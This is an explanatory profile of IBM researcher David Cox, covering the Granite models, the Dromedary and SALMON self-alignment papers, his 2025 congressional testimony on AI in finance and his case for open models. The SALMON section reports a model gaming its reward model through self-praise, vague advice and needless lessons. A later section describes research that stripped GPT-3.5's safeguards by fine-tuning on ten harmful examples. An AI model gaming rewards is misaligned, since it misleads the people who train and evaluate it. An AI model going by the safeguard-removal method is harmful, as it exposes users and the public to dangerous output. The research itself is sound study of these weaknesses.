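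Much of the gain in robustness came from the noise. Without it, accuracy under attack fell by 30.6 points, while accuracy on clean and corrupted pictures rose slightly. Adding the same noise to a standard network gave less than half of the full improvement, so the filters mattered too. But the simulation predicted real V1 responses about equally well with and without noise, so resemblance to V1, at least as measured here, cannot fully explain the gain. The researchers said that much theoretical work remained and suggested also simulating the stages before the cortex. Piper, Oliveira and Marques did so in *Explicitly Modeling Pre-Cortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (2024). Marques had been joint first author of the 2020 paper.

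### Vice president and Granite

Cox kept his post at the laboratory when he became vice president for AI models in March 2023. The earliest firmly dated use of his present title, vice president, AI Foundations, is in the announcement of the renamed laboratory on 29 April 2026. He leads IBM's research on language models and its research agenda for foundation models, the large, general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks.

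The main product of that research is Granite, IBM's family of open models for business use. Granite is best known for its language models, but IBM Research's *Introducing the IBM Granite 4.1 family of models* also covers vision and speech models, embedding models that help software search by meaning, and guardian models that check for harmful content.

IBM released its current language models, Granite 4.2, on 25 August 2026, according to van Weelie (2026) in *IBM releases Granite 4.2*. They come in sizes of 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters (weights). Their Apache 2.0 licence lets companies download and modify them, and sell products built on them. IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes models that work through a problem step by step and can use other software to carry out tasks. It credits the new training process to the Granite team, and Cox's part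 in the models is best understood as leadership.

These models are small by current standards, and Cox defends that choice. He told IBM Research that a model a tenth of the size can match a large model's ability about a year later, so any lead is expensive and short, and it becomes "foolish" to compete at the largest scale. The argument suits a company that makes small models, but a customer whose task needs the most capable model today may be better off paying for it than waiting a year.

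### Training a model on its own answers

In 2023 Cox co-authored two papers on self-alignment, which trains a language model on answers that it has produced or judged under written principles. At the time, developers usually began by training a model to imitate sample answers written by people. They then used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of the model's answers, a second program called the reward model learns from those comparisons to score answers, and the language model is trained to earn higher scores. RLHF can take more than a million human judgements.

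Zhiqing Sun of Carnegie Mellon University was the lead author of both papers, and Chuang Gan, of the MIT-IBM laboratory and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, was the last author. Cox was the sixth of eight authors on each.

The first paper produced a model called Dromedary from LLaMA-65b, a language model that Meta had trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, trained it in four stages:

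1. The model expanded 195 short prompts into a large set of questions. Twenty of these prompts aimed at questions that a model cannot answer reliably, such as those about future events.
2. For each question, the model read 16 written principles and five worked examples. It noted which principles applied and then answered. One example asked who would be US president in 2025. The sample reasoning pointed out that the model's knowledge ended in 2021 and chose the principles on helpfulness, candour and dated knowledge.
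3. The researchers trained the original model on these questions and answers with the principles, examples and reasoning removed. It learned to answer in the same way without having to read about 1,700 tokens (words or pieces of words) of instructions each time.
4. Because the answers were often too short, the researchers prompted the new model to write at length and trained the original model on the results.

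People supplied the 195 prompts, 16 principles and five examples, fewer than 300 lines in all. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, had used about 77,000 human annotations.

On a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, Dromedary chose the better of two answers 83% of the time, compared with 77% for the original LLaMA and 87% for ChatGPT. GPT-4, used as a judge, rated Dromedary's answers above those of OpenAI's Text-Davinci-003 but not above ChatGPT's. Dromedary also scored 69% on a multiple-choice test of truthfulness, higher than GPT-4, but the comparison is shaky because Sun and colleagues modified how the options were ranked and took the other models' scores from OpenAI. When the models had to write their own answers, 61% of Dromedary's were both truthful and informative, compared with 84% for Vicuna, a smaller model trained on ChatGPT's conversations.

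The fourth stage made the answers fuller but lowered some multiple-choice scores, which the researchers called a "verbose tax". Dromedary also sometimes made up facts, contrary to its own principles. The researchers did not test which of the 16 principles mattered and left human evaluation to later work.

### SALMON

Dromedary had learned only by imitation. The second paper, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *SALMON*, added reinforcement learning with the model's own judgements in place of new human ones. The researchers started from the larger LLaMA-2-70b and first trained it with an improved version of the Dromedary method, using six examples and 17 principles. They then proceeded as follows:

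1. The model wrote two answers, A and B, to each question.
2. For each of 14 further principles, the model judged which answer was better. Its score was log *P*(A) − log *P*(B), where *P* is the probability that it gave to choosing that answer. The researchers averaged the scores over both orders of presentation, in case the model favoured whichever answer came first.
3. They picked several principles at random for each question and turned some into their opposites. The principle with the largest difference in scores decided which answer counted as better.
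4. A reward model learned to give the better answer a higher score after reading the question, the answer and the chosen principles.
5. The language model practised answering questions, and the reward model scored each answer under three principles picked at random. A penalty kept the language model from drifting too far from its starting point.

If answer A beats answer B by 0.5 on conciseness and B beats A by 2 on honesty, B counts as better. If the researchers reverse the honesty principle so that it favors dishonesty, A counts as better. To succeed, the reward model therefore has to use the written principles rather than learn one fixed idea of a good answer.

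The benefit came when the language model learned to earn high scores without giving better answers. It praised itself, gave vague advice instead of solutions, and added needless lessons after solving mathematics problems. With ordinary RLHF, developers would collect new human judgements to correct this. The researchers still had to notice these habits, but they then wrote one new principle against each and reused the same reward model.

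The resulting model was Dromedary-2. MT-Bench, a test of two-part conversations, has GPT-4 mark the answers out of ten.

| Model | Sample answers written by people | Human comparisons collected for it | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | 6.88 |
| Dromedary-2 before reinforcement learning | 6 | 0 | 6.91 |
| Dromedary-2 | 6 | 0 | 7.37 |
| ChatGPT | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 7.94 |

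Matching Meta's assistant with six sample answers was a striking result. But the zeros in the third column cover only new comparisons, because the researchers had first trained the reward model on 160,000 human preferences published by Anthropic and 160,000 comparisons from another public dataset. Sun and colleagues went too far in saying that their work gave "a definitive confirmation" that AI feedback could fully replace human feedback, since their method began with so much human feedback.

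Dromedary-2's gain on MT-Bench may be partly due to the length of its answers. The researchers gave longer answers a bonus during training, and noted that users and well-trained AI assistants tend to prefer them. The judge on MT-Bench was also an AI assistant. The researchers again postponed evaluation by people, and reported that Dromedary-2 still invented facts and made errors in reasoning.

SALMON appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2024, and other researchers developed the approach further. *I-SHEEP* (2024), for example, has a model repeatedly generate and learn from its own data, and reports better results than methods such as Dromedary that do this once. Human feedback is still used, including at IBM, where Granite 4.2's training combines RLHF with rewards that a computer can verify.

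### Making models behave like software

More recently, Cox has been concerned that language models are unpredictable in ways that ordinary software is not. A programmer can use a well-made function without knowing how it works inside, and can sometimes prove that it will do what it should, but neither is true of a prompt. A prompt may also stop working when a developer switches models because, as Cox told IBM Research, nobody can specify how two models differ.

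IBM's Mellea project is an attempt to recover some of that discipline. Developers write ordinary code that calls functions, and the functions deal with the language model. For example, a company's program that has drafted a reply to a customer can check it for invented facts by calling a function from Granite Libraries, IBM's collection of such functions. The function might use a separate language model to judge the reply, or switch on an adapter, a small add-on that specialises the original model for the check. It then turns the result into a form that the program can use. IBM could replace one method with the other without the company having to rewrite its program.

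In 2018 Cox wanted systems that learned structured knowledge of the world, whereas Mellea puts the structure in the code around the model. This makes programs easier to build, test and repair, but a function that checks for invented facts still relies on a model to detect them and can be wrong.

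## Testimony to Congress and the public case for open models

Cox testified to Congress twice in 2025 about AI in finance, before a Senate Banking subcommittee on 30 July and a House Financial Services subcommittee on 18 September. He appeared as an IBM vice president and mostly wrote "we", meaning the company, so both testimonies are better evidence of IBM's position than of his own.

### Risks and recommendations

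In *Testimony of David Cox*, Cox (2025) told the senators that language models had changed the economics of AI. Companies used to collect data and train a separate system for each task, which made sense only where they had plenty of data and expected a good return. A language model can often take on a new task from written instructions alone. Cox expected financial companies to use such models to summarise contracts, prepare audit trails and answer customers' questions.

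He also named four risks. Large models use a lot of energy and are expensive to run, and finance executives had told him they were worried about the bills. Few developers fully disclose their training data, although banks and their regulators have good reason to ask about it. Companies fear losing control of sensitive data when they send it to a model in the cloud, and some have banned their staff from using certain services. The last risk was that the industry would adopt AI too slowly. Cox (2025) told the House in *Testimony of Dr. David Cox* that this was perhaps the most consequential risk.

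He offered little evidence for that ranking. He told both committees that AI tools had saved IBM's employees an estimated 3.9 million hours in 2024, and he told the House that IBM expected about $4.5 billion in productivity improvements by 2025. Both figures are IBM's own estimates, and IBM sells such tools. Neither measures what a bank or its customers would lose by waiting.

Cox made three recommendations at each hearing, but their content changed between July and September.

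| Recommendation | Senate, July | House, September |
|---|---|---|
| Support open models | Encourage open-source work and collaboration between universities, industry and government | Avoid laws that burden open-source AI or put it at a disadvantage to proprietary models |
| Regulate uses, not just the technology | Treat a model that summarises company filings differently from one that trades on its own | The same |
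| Require transparency | Companies should be able to learn what data trained a model, what decisions it influenced and what safeguards were in place | Companies and regulators should be able to learn whether they can test a model's accuracy, what decisions it influenced and what safeguards were in place |

The change in the last row is significant because the September version requires less of developers. A developer can let customers test a model's accuracy without telling them anything about its training data. Cox still told the House that secrecy about data was a problem, and he did not explain the change.

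Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee, asked whether AI in finance needed a new regulatory regime. According to MFDF's *House Financial Services Subcommittee Holds Hearing on AI in the US Financial System* (2025), Cox answered that guardrails could build on existing regulation and that Congress could make changes as needed. Matthew Reisman of the Centre for Information Policy Leadership gave a similar answer.

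Broadband Breakfast's *Senators Confront Benefits of AI in Finance and Insurance Markets* (2025) quotes Cox as opposing state-by-state regulation at the Senate hearing, but the attribution is uncertain. His written testimony does not mention the subject. The quoted remark is partly about participation in markets and may have come from Tal Cohen, the president of Nasdaq, who also testified.

### The argument for open models

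A bank that rents a closed model over the internet has to trust the vendor's account of how the model was made. The bank sends its data to someone else's computers, and the vendor can raise the price or withdraw the model. If the bank downloads an open model instead, it can run the model on its own machines, test it as much as it likes and keep the same version for years. Openness helps with several of the risks Cox named, and he told the Senate that open-source AI was one of the best ways to manage them.

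In *Open Source Wins*, a column looking ahead to 2026, Cox argued that open models protect customers from being locked in to one vendor and are easier to customise, because their users know something about how they were made. The law also lets people build on them, even to make a closed model. He thought it important that nobody own AI and that it not represent only one company's values. His precedent was open software such as Linux, which challenged the dominant proprietary systems in the 1990s and now runs much of the internet.

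Cox's standard of openness requires more than downloadable weights. Without naming the developers, he criticised "so-called open models" whose makers disclosed nothing about their training data and limited how much money users could make. He compared these releases to Microsoft giving away Windows in developing countries to keep Linux out.

The comparison with Linux works better for competition than for inspection. A programmer can find a mistake in Linux's source code and correct the line that causes it, but nobody can read billions of weights that way, and retraining a large model costs far more than rebuilding a program. Christian Lau, co-founder of Dynamo AI, told the House hearing that it is impossible to determine exactly why a generative model gave a particular answer, according to PYMNTS's *House Hearing Spotlights Banking's AI Promise and Pitfalls*. An open model lets a bank run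 more tests, but the bank may still be unable to explain an individual decision.

Cox also overstated what openness can do about sabotage. He wrote that countries distrust one another's models because it is easy to poison a model with compromised data, and that "genuinely open development solves that" by showing everyone what the training data was. Disclosure lets outsiders search the data, but they could easily miss a few harmful pages among billions, and a published list of sources does not prove that the developer trained the model only on those sources.

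The column is more personal than the testimonies. It begins with "My hope", although Cox signed it with his IBM title and used it to praise IBM's record. IBM sees a business in both open and closed models. In August 2026 it entered a partnership to sell OpenAI's closed models, the kind of product that Cox had warned could lock customers in. The partnership does not refute his argument, since he wanted open models to be available and competitive, and his testimony to both committees quoted a White House plan that left developers free to keep their models closed.

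### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

The main objection to open models is that their developers cannot take them back. A company that discovers criminals using its closed model can close their accounts, change the model or switch it off. Once people have downloaded an open model's weights, the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone use it.

This permanence is an advantage for honest users, such as a bank that has spent months testing a model and does not want the vendor to change it overnight. Defenders of open models also argue that a release should be judged against what people can already get. A small model built for business adds little danger if more capable models are already free to download. This is a good defence of Granite, but it does not help a developer decide whether to release the most capable model in the world.

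Users can also train safeguards out of a model. The customisation that Cox praises adjusts a model's weights, and a user can train it to answer harmful requests as easily as to understand insurance claims. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, by training it on just ten harmful examples through OpenAI's own service, for less than 20 cents. They also found that training on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards, so a bank customising a model might weaken them by accident.

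That experiment partly supports both sides. Closed models have the same weakness when their developers let customers train them, so keeping the weights secret does not fully protect against it. But OpenAI could inspect the training data that customers upload and refuse some of it, while the developer of an open model never sees what users do. Separate programs that screen a model's answers, such as IBM's guardian models, help a company that wants safe answers, but they do not remove this difference, because someone who wants harmful answers can run the model without them.

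In his two testimonies and the column, Cox did not discuss loss of control of AI, meaning that people could no longer correct or stop a system, or catastrophic misuse such as help with building weapons. Both hearings were about finance, so his silence there is not evidence of his views. But his public case for open models leaves the most serious version of the objection unanswered.

### Regulating uses, and Nicol Turner Lee's testimony

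Regulating uses is attractive because the same model may be harmless when it summarises documents but dangerous when it trades shares, and financial regulators already know a good deal about trading. A rule based only on the model would restrict summarising too much or trading too little.

However, some dangers exist before anyone puts a model to a regulated use. A criminal whom no bank regulator supervises may use a model to break into computer systems. A flaw in a popular model may also appear in hundreds of banks at once. *Sandbox or Quicksand* (Cazarín, 2025), an article for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, cites a 2024 US Treasury report that found most AI applications in finance were built on models from a few providers. If one provider failed, many banks could suffer. If many traders followed similar advice from similar models, they could inflate a bubble or deepen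 a crash.

Open models would help with the first of these problems, because a bank running its own copy does not depend on the developer's computers. The second would remain if most banks chose the same open model.

Supporters of use-based rules can reply that laws against fraud and hacking already cover criminals, and that it is hard to write a rule about models that stays current. The two approaches are also compatible, and Cox's Senate recommendations combined them because only the developer can reliably say what data it used to train a model. In September he dropped the question of training data, which moved him closer to regulating uses alone.

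Nicol Turner Lee, who directs the Center for Technology Innovation at the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, testified at the same House hearing and said she was speaking in her individual capacity. In *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), she agreed with Cox that existing law should apply to AI and that developers should be more transparent. She disagreed with him mostly about whom the rules should serve and whether anyone would enforce them.

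Cox wanted companies and, in September, regulators to be able to ask questions about a model, while Turner Lee wanted loan applicants to be told about the model. She recommended that Congress require companies to disclose when they use AI in decisions that could harm a consumer, even if a human makes the final decision, and that the companies be able to explain the result. Her main concern was discrimination, which Cox did not discuss in either written testimony. Nearly 50 million American adults have too little credit history for the usual models to score. Black consumers are twice as likely as white consumers to be unscored or rated subprime, and Hispanic consumers are one and a half times as likely. A model may infer an applicant's race from details such as a name or address, even when race is not in the data it receives.

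An open model would make it easier for researchers to look for such bias, but publishing the weights would not reveal any bias that came from a bank's own records or from how the bank uses the score.

Turner Lee also doubted that existing regulation was sound enough to build on. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had told lenders that they must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even when they used AI. By the time of the hearing, she said, the government had cut the bureau back and revoked or stopped much of its work on AI. She asked Congress to fund the regulators properly and to protect the states' power to act. Massachusetts, for example, had recently reached a $2.5 million settlement with a student lender over its use of AI and other practices. Cox's answer to Steil assumed a working regulatory framework, which is the most important weakness her testimony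 exposed in his.

They also differed on whether to go beyond regulating applications. For AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, Turner Lee wanted developers to build limits into the model itself and companies to monitor its use.

The committee was also considering regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules. Turner Lee supported them if they came with monitoring, disclosure and consumer protection. Cazarín rejected the Republican proposal for banks, calling it a "free pass" for the industry. At the earlier Senate hearing, Mark Warner had worried that Congress was repeating its failure to regulate social media, according to PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services*.

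### IBM's transparency ranking

In both testimonies, Cox cited the Foundation Model Transparency Index as evidence of IBM's openness. This Stanford-based project gives developers one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfy, such as disclosing the sources of their training data or how much energy they used.

Cox told the Senate that IBM's models had "emerged at the top of the rankings among peer model providers". *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), the latest edition at the time, does not support the claim as most listeners would have understood it. IBM scored below 65, near the average of 58. The developers of StarCoder, a model for writing code, scored highest with 85, and Aleph Alpha and AI21 Labs also finished well ahead of IBM. The claim could be true only if "peer" excluded all three, perhaps because they were not large technology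 companies. Cox was more cautious in September, when he told the House that the index placed IBM "among the most open of any peer provider".

IBM was one of only three developers to score on at least six of the ten indicators for training data, the subject Cox emphasised. But Bommasani and colleagues classed Granite as closed because the version they assessed was available only through an online service.

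The next edition came out in December 2025, after both hearings, and this time IBM was clearly first. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave it 95, the highest score in the index's history, while the 13 companies averaged about 41. IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did. Cox wrote in his column that IBM was 23 points ahead of second place, which is consistent with the score of 72 to 74 that the published averages imply for the runner-up, Writer.

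The score measures disclosure, not whether a model is safe or accurate. It also depends partly on how much effort a company puts into reporting. IBM was one of seven companies that prepared their own reports, and Wan and colleagues found that these companies scored considerably higher. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its models. IBM's score of 95 was for Granite 3.3, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), and IBM has since released newer models.

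The 2025 results support Cox's complaint that some open models are not very open. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release their weights. But both companies are Chinese, and Cox had written in the same column that developers in China were "walking the walk". That praise may be fair for releasing models, but not for disclosing how they were made. Writer came second with a closed model, so Congress could require much of the transparency Cox wants without requiring anyone to release weights.

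### Energy, speed and shrinking models

Cox told the Senat that, by some estimates, computing was on track to use more than the world's energy budget by 2040. He repeated the claim to the House and gave no source either time. It very probably originated in *Rebooting the IT Revolution*, a 2015 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and the Semiconductor Research Corporation. The report projected that by 2040 computing would need more energy than the world produces if the amount of computing kept growing and each operation used about as much energy as in mainstream systems of the time.

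The projection was a warning that chips had to become more efficient, and it is a poor forecast. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. It expected them to use about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, just under 3%. Those figures leave out phones and personal computers, but electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Data centres can still strain local power grids, which would have been a better argument for the small models Cox favours.

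Cox also argued that small models could outperform large ones where a bank must judge investments or detect fraud within microseconds. This cannot apply to language models like Granite. Even the smallest of IBM's Granite 4.0 Nano language models, released in October 2025, has about 350 million weights. If each takes up one byte, a chip that reads 3 trillion bytes a second needs more than 100 microseconds to read them all once, and it normally has to do so for every token of the answer. Decisions within microseconds need much smaller, specialised programs. Cox made a smaller mistake in the House testimony, where he dated the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue over Garry Kasparov to 1998.

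His 2026 claim that small models catch up with ones ten times their size in about a year has much better support. *Densing law of LLMs* (2025), by Xiao and colleagues, tests almost exactly this by comparing the size of each open model with the size a reference model would need to get the same scores. The size needed for a given score halved about every 3.5 months, or fell by a factor of about 11 in a year (2^(12/3.5)).

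Epoch AI, a research group, measured cost instead of size in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). It estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. For example, the cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. This fits Cox's claim but does not prove it, because costs also fall when chips improve or developers find cheaper ways to run a model of the same size.

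Both studies rely on benchmarks, and a small model that matches a large one on a test may still store fewer facts or do worse on unfamiliar tasks. But Cox's factor of ten is about right as a rule of thumb. If developers keep releasing small models, abilities that only the largest closed models have today could be free to download within a year or two. Keeping weights closed would then delay misuse more than prevent it, though even a year's delay could give banks and governments time to prepare.
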